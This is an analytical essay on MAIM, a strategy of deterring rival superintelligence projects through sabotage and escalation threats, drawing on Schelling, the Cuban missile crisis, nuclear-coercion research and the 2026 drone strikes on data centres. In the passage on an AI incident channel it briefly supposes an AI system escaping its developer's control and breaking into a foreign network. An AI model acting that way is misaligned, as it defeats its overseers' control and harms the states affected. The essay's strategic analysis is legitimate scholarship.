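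The developer might also lose something by stopping, especially if it expected a rival to finish first. If that loss were 10, its threshold in the first row would rise from 9% to 18%. Powell (2003) finds that missile defences make a state willing to run more risk and, unless they are extremely good, raise the chance of a nuclear attack on it. If AI gave the developer defences that prevented 60% of the damage from a war, its threshold in the first row would rise to 20% and the range would disappear.

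Risk accumulates over repeated rounds. At a 10% risk per round, the threatener in the first row would accept two rounds, which carry a combined risk of 19%, but not three, which carry 27%. After surviving two rounds, though, it faces the same choice as at the start if it thinks one more will make the developer stop, so a 10% risk again looks acceptable. It may therefore run a total risk that it would have refused at the outset.

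A developer may threaten its rival in return. If its government promises to retaliate for any sabotage, and this raises the risk of a round from 15% to 25%, the threatener in the first row should hold back. If the threatener does not believe the promise, it may go ahead and run the higher risk by mistake.

Dixit and colleagues model the Cuban crisis as a contest in which both sides create danger for thirteen days. Each day either side can concede. If neither does, disaster strikes with a probability that starts at 1% and reaches 100% on the last day, when they assume the United States would have invaded. Winning is worth 1 to each side and losing is worth -1. Disaster is worth between 0 and -10, and each side knows only its own value. One leader in ten would never concede, because disaster would be less bad for him than losing.

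In their solution, the chance of disaster over the crisis is close to 60%. They call their inputs informed guesses, so the figure is a rough indication at best, though the results changed little when they varied the maximum cost of disaster between 5 and 20. The leaders who fear disaster most concede early, so only those who fear it least remain by the last two days. The chance that either side will concede therefore falls sharply when the danger is greatest.

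By the same reasoning, a developer that had continued through several attacks would be more likely to be the kind that never stops. The threatener would then have less reason to expect the next attack to succeed, even if that attack were more dangerous than the last.

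## The dispute over applying the argument to AI projects

As proposed, MAIM relies mostly on denial, which in principle could work without any danger of war. But its defenders also want early attacks to show that worse may follow, which brings them close to Schelling's argument.

### What MAIM runs on

Hendrycks and Khoja published their defence of MAIM in September 2025, six months after the original proposal. They say that MAIM depends neither on retaliation nor on the developer finding out who attacked it. If a developer expects somebody to corrupt its training runs, the prospect of failure may deter it, whoever is responsible.

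Staying anonymous makes sense for denial but not for a threat that leaves something to chance. A developer can end a shared danger only if it knows whose demand to meet. Its government is also less likely to end up at war with a state it has not identified, although it might blame the wrong one.

In the same essay, Hendrycks and Khoja also want early attacks to show a determined rival that other states are willing to go further. Where other communication has failed, the rival learns from the first attack that it has crossed a line. But this works only if the rival knows who attacked and why, so the attacking state has to choose between hiding its part and sending the message.

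The meaning of "further" is also unclear. It could mean better sabotage, which is still denial, or missile strikes that the threatener would have to choose to launch, which raises doubts about whether it would. It could also mean that each step makes events harder to control, which is Schelling's idea. Hendrycks and Khoja define deterrence as shaping a rival's perception of risk, which covers all three.

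MAIM has been compared with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by attacking it first. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with. An attack on an American, Chinese or Russian AI project would carry some danger of nuclear war, whether or not the attacker wanted to exploit that danger. MAIM is therefore probably best understood as a threat of denial at lower levels of escalation, with a mostly unspoken threat of shared danger at higher levels.

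### Measures that make war less likely

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes safeguards for MAIM, such as an agreed escalation ladder and remote data centres, to keep sabotage from growing into war. Delaney lists similar measures for anyone who prefers MAIM to an unrestrained American race, and adds that developers could stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity. Rivals could then see the developers' progress and disrupt it with cyberattacks instead of missiles.

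These measures make a threatened attack more credible but less frightening to the developer, because the attack is less likely to lead to nuclear war. In the first example, a missile strike made sense only if the threatener thought the rival's success was more than three-eighths as bad as nuclear war. If remote siting cut the strike's chance of starting such a war from 0.3 to 0.1, that threshold would fall to one-eighth.

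Sabotage then has to work much better to make up for the lost pressure. In the worked example, a developer that continued risked a war costing $w$, with probability $q$, for a project worth $v$. If $p$ is the chance that the operation halts the project by itself, the developer should stop if

$$q > \frac{(1-p)v}{(1-p)v+w}$$

If $v$ is 50 and $w$ is 100, reducing the risk of war from 20% to 5% through safer siting and clearer signals would raise the success rate the operation needs from 50% to about 90%. At a 1% risk, it would need to succeed 98% of the time.

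If there is no risk of war, the developer can lose only the cost of finishing the project. If a project worth 50 would cost another 10 to complete, sabotage has to succeed more than 80% of the time to make stopping worthwhile. If it would cost only another 2, the figure rises to 96%. Pure denial is therefore weakest just before the project succeeds, when the threatener is most afraid.

A clear ladder has a similar drawback. Schelling's climbers feel pressure because they cannot tell how dangerous the next step will be. If both sides know the steps, the developer can carry on until the threatener's next step would be suicidal. But without an agreed ladder, a government might mistake a minor act of sabotage for the opening of a war. If denial works, MAIM's trade of less pressure for less danger is justified. If it doesn't, the safeguards weaken the other reason a developer might have for stopping,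 which is fear of escalation.

A developer that wanted to resist might do the opposite of what MAIM recommends and place likely targets near civilians. Karl Mueller of RAND, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), notes that a state can make its threats of limited retaliation more believable this way. An attack on the targets would then seem more likely to escalate.

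### Whether sabotage would be enough

Mueller had already co-written *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), the RAND commentary which objects that halting a programme is about as bad for a developer as having it sabotaged.

David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's response, doubts that sabotage would set the developer back even that much. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice a corrupted run and go back to the last sound version. Malware meant to destroy chips would have to work on different kinds of hardware run by different organisations, and operators could stop it by cutting the power. He therefore expects sabotage to delay a project but not prevent its success. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, is just as doubtful about missiles, because he thinks neither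 the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

Abecassis argues that if sabotage only delays a project, MAIM has to rely on punishment, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI, which brings a much higher risk of uncontrolled escalation. He regards this as a flaw, but in Schelling's terms that risk might also make the developer stop. Abecassis accepts that cautious leaders might give up a project if they were nearly certain of losing a huge investment or starting a dangerous conflict, even if the expected gain favoured continuing.

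Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. They hope it will hold back the most destabilising projects for some years, perhaps through a series of delays, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify. They add that a developer that protects its project and refuses to negotiate, even after several attacks, will have revealed its intentions, and other states could then justifiably consider "sober next steps". They do not specify these steps, but the higher rungs of the ladder are the obvious candidates. Their answer to the weakness of denial seems to depend on more dangerous measures.

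Abecassis also argues that MAIM is circular, because threats of sabotage are meant to persuade rivals to accept inspections, but the threatener needs something like inspections to know when to carry out the threat. The threatener might have to begin by threatening assets with no clear connection to dangerous AI, which Abecassis says seems unprecedented. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states will not rush to accept inspections without a strong reason, and that the threat of sabotage provides one. This explains why a developer might agree to inspections, but not how a threatener could make a convincing first threat without them.

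Delaney suggests a form of sabotage whose effects might outlast the attack. China could hide malicious code in an American model, or simply claim to have done so, and the United States might then not trust the model with military work. A false claim would be easy to make and would probably carry less risk of war than a physical attack. But it would fail if the developer could check the model or train a clean one quickly.

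### Whether the developer could deter the attack

Wildeford and Delaney point out that a developer's government can make threats too. In its 2018 nuclear posture review, the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might decide that American dominance was less dangerous than nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative in which the United States promises massive retaliation, protects its data centres and makes its progress hard to judge. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without firm agreement on thresholds and the escalation ladder.

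Mueller doubts that a threat to retaliate in kind would be enough. A state that was losing the race might gladly sacrifice its own AI projects to destroy the leader's more advanced ones. The developer would have to threaten something worse, which would be harder to believe. Mueller also thinks that some attacks are too small or too ambiguous to provoke a nuclear response, but that nobody knows in advance where the limit lies, perhaps not even the government under attack. This uncertainty, which Schelling described, helps the developer because an attacker that escalates slowly may cross the limit by mistake.

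The two sides also disagree about who would be the aggressor. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Rehman and colleagues as calling threats to sabotage superintelligence projects "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that those words describe the pursuit of total dominance, and that sabotage would be self-defence. They expect attitudes to change as officials grasp the danger, and point out that mutual assured destruction would also have sounded absurd in 1930.

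A change in attitudes toward strikes on AI projects could reduce the danger of war, since a government might feel less pressure to retaliate for an attack that its own public and allies thought justified. Wildeford observes that governments currently see training AI as normal and legitimate, and missile strikes on data centres as unacceptable. The view of the country developing the AI matters most, because its government decides how to respond, but that country would probably be the last to accept that such strikes can be justified.

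Hendrycks and Khoja also complain that critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. Poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs could lead states to attack too early even if nobody had proposed MAIM. A country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Mazarr argues that MAIM would increase the danger by committing both sides to start a war over ambiguous evidence, and in the earlier critique he and his colleagues feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

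Much of this disagreement depends on what governments would do if nobody adopted MAIM. Mazarr says American officials and AI leaders assume they are ahead and can stay there, while most reports suggest that Chinese experts see the competition as gradual. Mueller adds that China might be content to let the United States go first and then copy its work, which would make spying more useful than sabotage. If these attitudes last, an official policy of MAIM would add a danger that is now largely absent. But current behaviour is weak evidence of how governments would react to fully autonomous AI research, which is the situation Hendrycks and Khoja have in mind.

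### How much a rival would have to fear

James Fearon, a political scientist writing in the same collection as Mueller, thinks even superintelligence would be unlikely to end mutual nuclear vulnerability. An attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. The defender could make the attack harder still by using decoys, or by moving forces according to a coin toss that no computer could predict. If the attacker's missile defences became nearly perfect, the defender could smuggle warheads into the attacker's country.

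Fearon gives the example of North Korea, whose economy is tiny beside that of the United States. Its nuclear weapons still make it quite safe from invasion, and American superiority has not forced it to stop developing them. Like Powell, he compares conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions, and conflicts between conventional powers to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins.

This undermines the case for MAIM in two ways. A state that expects its nuclear weapons to survive can wait, because it could still resist a rival with superintelligence by raising the risk of nuclear war. Fearon also says that a nuclear state can answer any kind of coercion this way if the matter is important enough to it, so a developer could respond to threats against its project by raising the risk itself.

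Fearon says he has no considered view on whether AI systems might themselves become a threat. Nuclear weapons would give a government little protection if a rival lost control of a superintelligence. Fear of an AI accident might therefore still motivate sabotage, even by governments that Fearon had reassured about their arsenals.

Mueller emphasises what leaders believe, whether or not it is true. A government might attack because it wrongly expects to lose its ability to retaliate. He cites Japan, which launched a disastrous war out of strategic desperation in 1941, and suggests that Chinese leaders facing a decisive loss in the AI race might feel similar desperation. He therefore advises the leading state not to exaggerate what AI will do for its military power. The American government has limited control over this, because companies seeking investment have strong reasons to make large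 claims.

The effect of Fearon's argument depends on whom it persuades. In the worked example, if both sides expect superintelligence to be decisive and put their stakes at 50, the threat needs a risk of war above 33%. If Fearon persuaded both that much less was at stake, a far smaller risk would be enough. If he persuaded only the threatener, it would no longer accept a risk large enough to stop the developer.

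The most troubling case may be that he persuades only the developer. The project would then be worth 10 to the developer, while the threatener still expected to lose 50. The threatener would accept a risk of up to 50%, although anything above 9% would be enough to stop the developer. The two sides could settle early if they knew this about each other, but otherwise the threatener might run several times more risk than it needed to.

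Fearon and Mueller both doubt that a war would simply happen. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely, and worries more about each side's fear of the other during an intense crisis. Mueller assumes that wars do not start by accident, and considers the historical evidence for this strong. But he also warns that small wars can grow out of something even smaller and turn into big ones. If they are right, a threat against an AI project would risk war mainly through what frightened leaders might decide, and much less through collisions or faulty equipment.

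### Delaney's estimate

Delaney puts the chance that MAIM will restrain the United States at about 25%. The estimate starts with a 70% chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States has superintelligence and no other country has anything similar. Delaney uses "disempowerment" to mean that the Communist Party has lost power or that China is no longer a great power. The 70% is then multiplied by the two 60% chances given earlier, that China would mount damaging attacks and that the United States would then back down.

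The American decision to back down is the closest of these to Schelling's argument, because the United States would be giving in to the danger of war as well as to the damage. The Chinese attacks depend mostly on sabotage. Delaney counts only attacks that cause a delay of at least six months, so the figures imply a 42% chance of such a delay, whether or not the United States then backs down. They also imply a chance of about 17% that China attacks and the United States carries on. Delaney does not estimate how often this would lead to war.

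The result is very sensitive to small changes in these figures. Lowering each by ten percentage points would make it 15%, and raising each by ten would make it 39%. The figures also leave out cases in which the threat works before any attack. Delaney notes that the United States might decide not to race at all, or not to race visibly, if it expected China to attack and itself to back down.

One reason Delaney gives for expecting the United States to back down is that China would probably accept limits on its own AI if it was worried enough to attack. If China instead sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own, the United States would probably escalate. American leaders might also find it easier to stop if they could cite their own safety concerns. But hawks might portray any agreement as surrender.

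Delaney separately considers whether MAIM would be good. That depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely developers are to make superintelligence safe with and without extra time, and how much one values a future in which China shares power. Even some missile strikes might be worth the danger if safety is almost impossible without a long pause, but avoiding escalation comes first if MAIM makes nuclear war likely enough and the war would be terrible enough.

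### Strategies that need less of the threat

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. He thinks promises alone would not be enough because the two governments trust each other so little. He would add close intelligence on rival projects, enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind, and above all resilience to attacks and other harm from AI. To build resilience, governments would spread out and protect data centres, strengthen cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, and prepare to keep operating during disruptions.

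Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic that kept the Cold War stable, because it requires each side to stay ready to strike first. His alternative depends on superintelligence arriving through many uneven steps, so that no state sees a single moment when it must act or be dominated. He accepts that both governments could change their minds if such a moment came.

RAND's "AGI Rideout" strategy, named for riding out an attack, also relies on resilience. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. Their priority is to avoid a strategic disaster whatever course the technology takes, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

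Resilience makes an attack less worthwhile. If better protection cut the missile strike's chance of success from 0.8 to 0.2, while the chance of nuclear war stayed at 0.3, the strike would make sense only for a threatener that considered the rival's success at least one and a half times as bad as nuclear war. But the threatener might act before the protection was ready, especially if it feared losing its last chance to intervene. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a secretive, heavily protected race would invite panic. Mueller acknowledges that a state cannot both maximize its protection and stay vulnerable enough to reassure its rivals. He adds that protection is expensive and that private companies may resist paying for it.

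Stealing the developer's model is another way to reduce the threatening state's fear. One comment under Wildeford's article treats theft as a mild form of MAIM, because it narrows the gap between the two countries. A state that can copy a rival's best model has less reason to risk war over it, and governments already expect spying. However, theft would not protect against AI accidents, and two states would then be able to cause one.

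Miles Brundage, another contributor to the RAND collection, would reserve military threats for extreme cases. He wants countries to agree on basic safety and security standards, with trade and technology penalties for breaking them. If a violation created a clear and imminent danger, a coalition of states that followed the rules could threaten security action. He distinguishes such a threat from a pre-emptive strike, which becomes more tempting partly because no such standards exist. A developer could meet these standards without giving up all advanced AI, so it would lose less by complying with them than by complying with a demand to end its whole programme.

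Abecassis would also keep the threat, but set the threshold earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the building of very large data centres, which are easier to monitor. The developer would have more time to comply, but it would also lose some useful AI, and the threatener would have to convince it that a distant danger was already worth a war.

### A channel for AI incidents

After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The next exchange is due by November. In its statement the following day, China used the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, 2026).

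A channel like this could prevent dangerous misunderstandings. If a fire destroyed a data centre during a crisis, the developer's government would have to decide quickly whether a rival had attacked it. If an AI system escaped its developer's control and broke into a foreign network, the victim might mistake it for a state operation. In either case, a prompt call could give both governments time to find out what had happened before they responded.

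The channel would also make brinkmanship less frightening, since misunderstanding could turn a confrontation into a war. But it could make giving way easier. A developer could use the channel to explain how it had stopped, and the threatener could confirm that it was withdrawing its forces and ending its cyberattacks. In the worked example, a 5% chance of war after the developer stopped almost eliminated the range of risk in which the threat could work. If the channel removed that remaining danger without much reducing the danger of defying the threat, it would make the threat more effective.

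Covert sabotage could ruin the channel that governments use to explain genuine accidents to each other. A government that damaged a rival's project would probably deny it over that channel. If the rival later discovered the lie, it would have little reason to believe the next denial, even a true one made during a crisis.

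## Evidence from nuclear crises

If threats against AI projects would endanger peace mainly through the decisions of frightened leaders, the best evidence comes from leaders who have faced such a danger. The most closely studied case is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Historians agree that the crisis was dangerous, but that alone does not support Schelling's argument, because a danger that leaders did not know about could not have made them give way. The argument also requires that leaders feared a war neither side would have chosen, and that this fear changed what they did.

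### What each side knew about the accidents over Cuba

In 1962 the Soviet Union secretly shipped nuclear missiles to Cuba. An American U-2 spy plane photographed the launch sites on 14 October. On 22 October President Kennedy demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles and announced a naval blockade, while his forces prepared to bomb and invade the island. On 28 October the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. Kennedy promised in return not to invade Cuba, and his brother Robert, the attorney general, privately told the Soviet ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin that the United States would remove its missiles from Turkey within a few months.

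Pauly and McDermott summarize the usual account, which treats the Cuban missile crisis as brinkmanship. In this account, the blockade put pressure on Khrushchev because ships might exchange fire. Several accidents then made events seem to be slipping out of control, and Khrushchev was less willing than Kennedy to tolerate the danger. The worst accidents happened on 27 October, the day before the settlement, and the two governments knew very different amounts about each.

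On the morning of 27 October 1962, a Soviet anti-aircraft crew shot down a U-2 over Cuba and killed the pilot. Soviet generals on the island had ordered the attack without Moscow's permission. This was the kind of lost control that Schelling described, but Kennedy and his advisers mostly took it for a deliberate escalation by Moscow. Khrushchev misread it too, and wrote to Fidel Castro the next day as though the Cubans had fired. American planners had intended to bomb any site that shot down a U-2, but Kennedy held off.

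On the same day, another U-2 pilot lost his way on a flight to the North Pole and strayed over Soviet territory. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him, and American fighters left Alaska to bring him home, carrying air-to-air missiles with nuclear warheads because of the alert. Khrushchev complained about the intrusion in his letter accepting the settlement, and pointed out that his forces could have mistaken the plane for a nuclear bomber. This complaint is the clearest sign that any of the accidents worried him. The most dangerous part of the incident was the nuclear warheads on the American fighters, which he probably did not know about.

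The encounter with the Soviet submarine B-59 now seems the most frightening incident, but it had no effect on either leader. US Navy ships found the submarine near the blockade line and dropped small depth charges to make it surface. Heat and equipment failures had already worn down the Soviet submarine crews, according to the National Security Archive (2012), a research institute at George Washington University. In *Vasili Arkhipov*, Stamper (2022) writes that the captain ordered his crew to ready a nuclear torpedo that the Americans did not know was aboard, and credits Arkhipov, another officer, with preventing its use.

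How close B-59's crew came to firing is uncertain. The story relies heavily on one crew member, Vadim Orlov, and the National Security Archive reports that Arkhipov's only known public statement shows him very unhappy with the published version. But History News Network's *Newly Translated Documents Give Fuller Picture of Nuclear Danger* (2022) reports evidence that the captain panicked after aggressive American tactics blinded and disoriented him. The incident was still little known when a conference in Cuba discussed it in October 2002, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers*, so it cannot have helped either side coerce the other.

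Kennedy also misjudged the danger of invading Cuba. In addition to the missiles he wanted removed, Soviet forces there had short-range nuclear weapons that they could have used against a landing. Robert McNamara, his defence secretary, said he learned of these warheads only in 1992. Because Moscow had kept them secret, they did nothing to deter an invasion, though they would have made one far more dangerous.

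### What frightened Khrushchev and Kennedy

Before any of these accidents, Khrushchev feared that the crisis could escalate into a war that neither he nor Kennedy wanted. Notes from a meeting of the Soviet leadership on 22 October record his worry that the Americans would attack, Soviet forces would respond, and a big war would follow. In a letter to Kennedy on 26 October, he compared the crisis to a rope whose knot grew tighter the harder each side pulled.

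By 25 October 1962 Khrushchev was already willing to give up the missiles in Cuba for a promise not to invade, so the accidents two days later may have hurried him but did not persuade him to seek a settlement. He also had reports that an American invasion might be close. Kennedy could have chosen to invade, and American conventional superiority around Cuba made that threat quite believable. Khrushchev may therefore have given way to an ordinary threat of invasion, made more frightening because nobody could say where the fighting would stop. This is closer to Schelling's account of limited war than to his example of a roulette wheel that could set off a general war.

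On the evening of 27 October, Robert Kennedy came close to explicitly making the kind of threat Schelling described. He told Dobrynin that American generals wanted to retaliate for the loss of the U-2, and that once shooting began, a chain reaction might be very hard to stop. By some accounts, Khrushchev had already decided to settle when Dobrynin's report reached him.

Fear influenced Kennedy as well. He let the shootdown go unanswered and gave up the missiles in Turkey. He had recently read *The Guns of August*, Barbara Tuchman's history of how governments blundered into the First World War, and his brother recalled that he did not want anyone to write a similar book about Cuba. The shared danger led to an uneven bargain. A threatener that hoped to frighten a developer into stopping might likewise have to make concessions of its own.

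In *The Influence of Nuclear Weapons in the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1985), Trachtenberg examined American records and found no sign that Kennedy's advisers had compared arsenals and concluded that their larger one made it safe to be tough. They feared nuclear war even though they were ahead. But the imbalance seems to have affected Moscow, which avoided putting its strategic forces on full alert. If Trachtenberg is right, the danger of war affected the side with the weaker arsenal more. China, whose arsenal is smaller, would then have a harder time frightening the United States out of an AI project than the United States would have frightening China out of one.

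### Whether wars start without a decision

Trachtenberg denied that leaders lost control of events in 1914. He also pointed out, in a passage that Hymans and colleagues quote, that the theory of inadvertent war owed much to that "single historical episode". If he is right on both points, the theory loses its main example.

Quackenbush (2023) notes in *The problem with accidental war* that theories of deterrence and bargaining still rely on the idea of accidental war, although modern research suggests that deliberate choices began the First World War. CNAS (2024), an American think tank, finds few conflicts in history that broke out without leaders' authorisation, and cites Kennedy's restraint over the U-2 as typical. Pottinger and Turpin (2024), writing about Taiwan, argue that governments that wrongly believe accidents cause wars will be too timid to deter China.

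This work bears directly on the danger of war, but only indirectly on whether threats succeed. Tuchman's book influenced Kennedy whether or not its account of 1914 was right. A commentary on Trachtenberg's work published by H-Diplo, an online forum for historians, argues that moves towards war in 1914 could not be separated from diplomacy, since only the danger of war would make states compromise. Leaders who fear losing control may also take more care to keep it, so their fear may itself make inadvertent wars rarer.

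An accident can also lead to war by provoking leaders into deciding to fight. When the American battleship *Maine* blew up in Havana harbour in 1898, the explosion so angered Congress that it chose war with Spain. President McKinley later said that a peaceful solution might otherwise have been possible. Pauly and McDermott use the case to show how quickly emotion can override strategy.

### Accidents that the other side never saw

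In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used the American military's handling of nuclear weapons to test two theories about accidents. One holds that organisations can run hazardous technology almost without accidents if they make safety a priority, train constantly and build in backups. The other, normal accidents theory, holds that serious accidents will eventually happen in systems that are complex and tightly coupled, meaning that a failure in one part spreads quickly to others. American nuclear forces had plenty of money and strong reasons to be careful, so they should have been a favourable case for the first theory.

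Sagan nevertheless found a long list of close calls, many of them during the Cuban crisis. On 25 October a guard at an airfield in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder and shot at it. The alarm spread to other bases, and at one in Wisconsin the wrong bell rang, sending pilots to fighters armed with nuclear missiles. An officer stopped them before they took off. On 28 October radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile heading from Cuba to Florida. It was a false alarm, caused when a satellite appeared over the horizon while they were running a test tape that simulated such an attack.

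Sagan concluded that the record fitted normal accidents theory better, though none of the accidents he studied caused a war. His findings support Schelling's claim that a crisis creates real danger, but they also show a weakness in using that danger as a threat. Soviet leaders could not see most of it, so in most of these incidents the United States ran a risk without gaining any leverage. Neither the bear mistaken for a saboteur nor the test tape mistaken for a missile launch, for example, can have made Khrushchev more willing to give way.

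Some leaders have deliberately made the danger easier to see. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, Kennedy wrote to NATO's commander in Europe that the Soviet Union had to be "made to realize the great risks of escalation to nuclear war". In October 1969, Nixon sent eighteen B-52 bombers with thermonuclear weapons towards Soviet airspace, hoping that Moscow would press North Vietnam to make peace. Pauly and McDermott report that one base used untrained crews to load the bombers, and that two of the planes flew so close together that an official report called the operation unsafe.

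Nixon's 1969 nuclear alert created a real risk of an accident, but it did not sway the people he wanted to influence. North Vietnamese officials thought he was a calculating man pretending to be unpredictable, and they could see that he was withdrawing American troops. Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, took his behaviour as a sign of weakness.

Russia's threats during its war in Ukraine provide a more recent, though weaker, case. Janice Gross Stein, a contributor to the roundtable by Hymans and colleagues, notes that in the first year of the war Moscow made only veiled verbal threats and did not put strategic nuclear forces on alert. The danger of nuclear war was still enough to keep the United States out of the fighting. Even before the invasion, President Biden had ruled out sending American forces because he feared that fighting Russia directly could start a world war. But his government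 supplied Ukraine with increasingly powerful weapons, checking Russia's reaction after each step. An AI developer might respond to threats the same way, by avoiding the most provocative work and expanding the rest in small steps.

### Counting threats

Case studies leave a lot of room for interpretation, so some political scientists have counted cases instead. In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann examined more than 200 compellent threats of force made between 1918 and 2001. Threats from states with nuclear weapons succeeded about a fifth of the time, and threats from other states about a third. After allowing for other differences, and for the possibility that nuclear states choose harder disputes, they found that nuclear weapons made success no more likely.

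They attribute this to the limits of nuclear weapons. A compellent threat works best if the threatener can seize what it wants, or can carry out the punishment with little harm to itself. Nuclear weapons are poor tools for seizing things, and using them would greatly harm the threatener. This reasoning suggests that a threatener would gain more from sabotage that stops an AI project than from its nuclear arsenal.

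Matthew Kroenig reached a more favourable conclusion in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013). He studied only crises between nuclear-armed states, counted each state's position separately to get 52 observations, and found that the state with the larger arsenal was more likely to achieve its aims. He thinks such a state can accept more danger because it expects to suffer less in a nuclear war. Powell's formula gives the same result. If a larger arsenal halved the harm that the state in the earlier example would suffer in a nuclear war, its resolve would rise from 18% to 33%.

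The two studies partly answer different questions. Sechser and Fuhrmann count explicit demands for change, most of them aimed at states without nuclear weapons. Kroenig counts as victories some cases in which a state only kept what it had, which is usually easier. His 52 observations come from only twenty crises, so a few disputed cases could change the result. Critics have found his historical case studies less convincing. Neither study isolates the effect of the fear of losing control. A state with nuclear weapons may win because its opponent fears a deliberate attack, or lose because its opponent doubts there is any danger.

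Sechser and Fuhrmann also think that leaders rarely make the kind of threat Schelling described, because in a crisis they try to keep control. They call the idea that leaders often make such threats "the brinkmanship myth". President Kennedy's refusal to retaliate after the U-2 was shot down fits their view. But Robert Kennedy's warning to Dobrynin suggests that a leader can work hard to stay in control while telling the other side that he may fail.

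### The psychological critique and the replies to it

Pauly and McDermott think scholars have misidentified where chance comes from. They sort Schelling's sources of risk into accidents, loss of self-control and loss of control over others, and argue that accidents matter mainly because of the other two. People under stress decide quickly and emotionally. Laboratory research suggests that anger makes people take more risks and expect to win, while fear makes them more cautious and pessimistic. The same threat could therefore make one leader back down and another attack.

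Robert Jervis found that leaders tend to see a rival government as more united and disciplined than it is. This probably explains why Kennedy's advisers read the U-2 shootdown over Cuba as Moscow's decision. This tendency is also a serious problem for the theory, because a threat that relies on the threatener's imperfect control will not impress a rival who believes that control is perfect.

Joshua Rovner, another contributor to the roundtable, adds that vague threats suggest a lack of resolve, since a determined state would say clearly what it will do. Leaders who are aggressive with conventional weapons have repeatedly become cautious with nuclear ones. He concludes that threats that leave something to chance may neither coerce anyone nor cause wars. Pauly and McDermott reply that they share Rovner's doubts about coercion in principle, but that the net effect is still unclear.

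The long absence of nuclear war gives Rovner's second conclusion only modest support. Pauly and McDermott count about twenty nuclear crises. If each had carried an independent 5% chance of nuclear war, the world would still have had a 36% chance of getting through all of them. At 10% each, the chance would have been 12%. The record makes very high risks unlikely, but it does not show whether the risk per crisis was 1% or 5%, and that difference would matter a great deal to a government considering a strike on a data centre.

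Pauly and McDermott acknowledge a puzzle they cannot solve, which is that a leader who seems to have lost control cannot easily promise that the danger will end once the target gives way. In their example from 1757, the French general Montcalm besieged a British fort and warned the defenders that he might be unable to restrain his indigenous allies. The British held out for another week, then surrendered after he promised them safe passage. His allies, who had expected plunder as their only payment, attacked the retreating column and killed or injured dozens of people. Montcalm had been right about his lack of control, so he could not keep his promise.

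### Halting a project instead of withdrawing missiles

Khrushchev could give up the missiles in Cuba and keep the long-range missiles on Soviet soil. Kennedy also gave him a concession he could show his allies. A developer that halted its most advanced AI project would give up the capability itself, perhaps ceding it to a rival still working on its own project. To match Kennedy's offer, the threatener would probably have to stop its own project too, and prove that it had.

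Compliance was also easier to check in 1962 than it would be with AI. American planes photographed the launch sites as Soviet crews took them apart, and ships' crews uncovered missiles on deck for inspection at sea. The warheads were harder to track. The National Security Archive (2013) reports that the last of them left Cuba on 1 December, more than a month after the settlement, and American intelligence had never confirmed that they were there. Trained AI models would be harder to track than the warheads, because a developer can copy a model and keep it anywhere, though data centres resemble the launch sites.

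In 1962 the American and Soviet governments disagreed about how much the missiles in Cuba mattered. McNamara thought they barely changed the military balance, but Kennedy had publicly warned Moscow not to install them, and he could point to photographs of the weapons and their location. A government that feared a rival's AI project would have to persuade the rival, and probably its own allies, that the danger was real. If the developer thought superintelligence was many years away, it might see sabotage as an unprovoked attack. It would then be likely to respond with more anger than fear, on Pauly and McDermott's account of emotion.

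Pauly and McDermott say their argument may not apply outside nuclear crises. But the definition of a nuclear crisis they use requires only a disruptive event that makes fighting between two nuclear-armed states more likely, even if the event doesn't involve nuclear weapons. Openly sabotaging an American or Chinese AI project would meet it. Leaders on both sides would then be judging each other's control, anger and willingness to stop, and they would have no photograph to establish what the dispute was about.

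## Evidence from physical attacks on data centres and similar sites

Governments repeatedly attacked data centres in 2026, so there is direct evidence about one of the harsher steps on the MAIM ladder. All of these attacks happened in wars that had already begun, and no attacker demanded that its enemy halt an AI project. The attacks can show how governments react to losing data centres during a war, but they are much weaker evidence of how governments would react to a strike that started one.

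### Strikes in the Gulf and Tehran

On 1 March 2026, soon after the United States and Israel began a joint military campaign against Iran, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. Another drone landed near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. Each AWS region has at least three physically separate "availability zones", so that if one fails, the others can take over. The UAE region lost two of its three zones. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* lists banks, payment firms and a ride-hailing service among the businesses that reported disruption. AWS reported no deaths.

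Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had chosen the Bahrain site because AWS ran work for the American military there. AWS declined to comment. According to UNN's *Data centers have become new strategic targets in the Middle East war*, Bloomberg reported a possible connection with AI, with experts pointing out that Amazon has a $1.2 billion contract with the Israeli government to provide AI services to its army.

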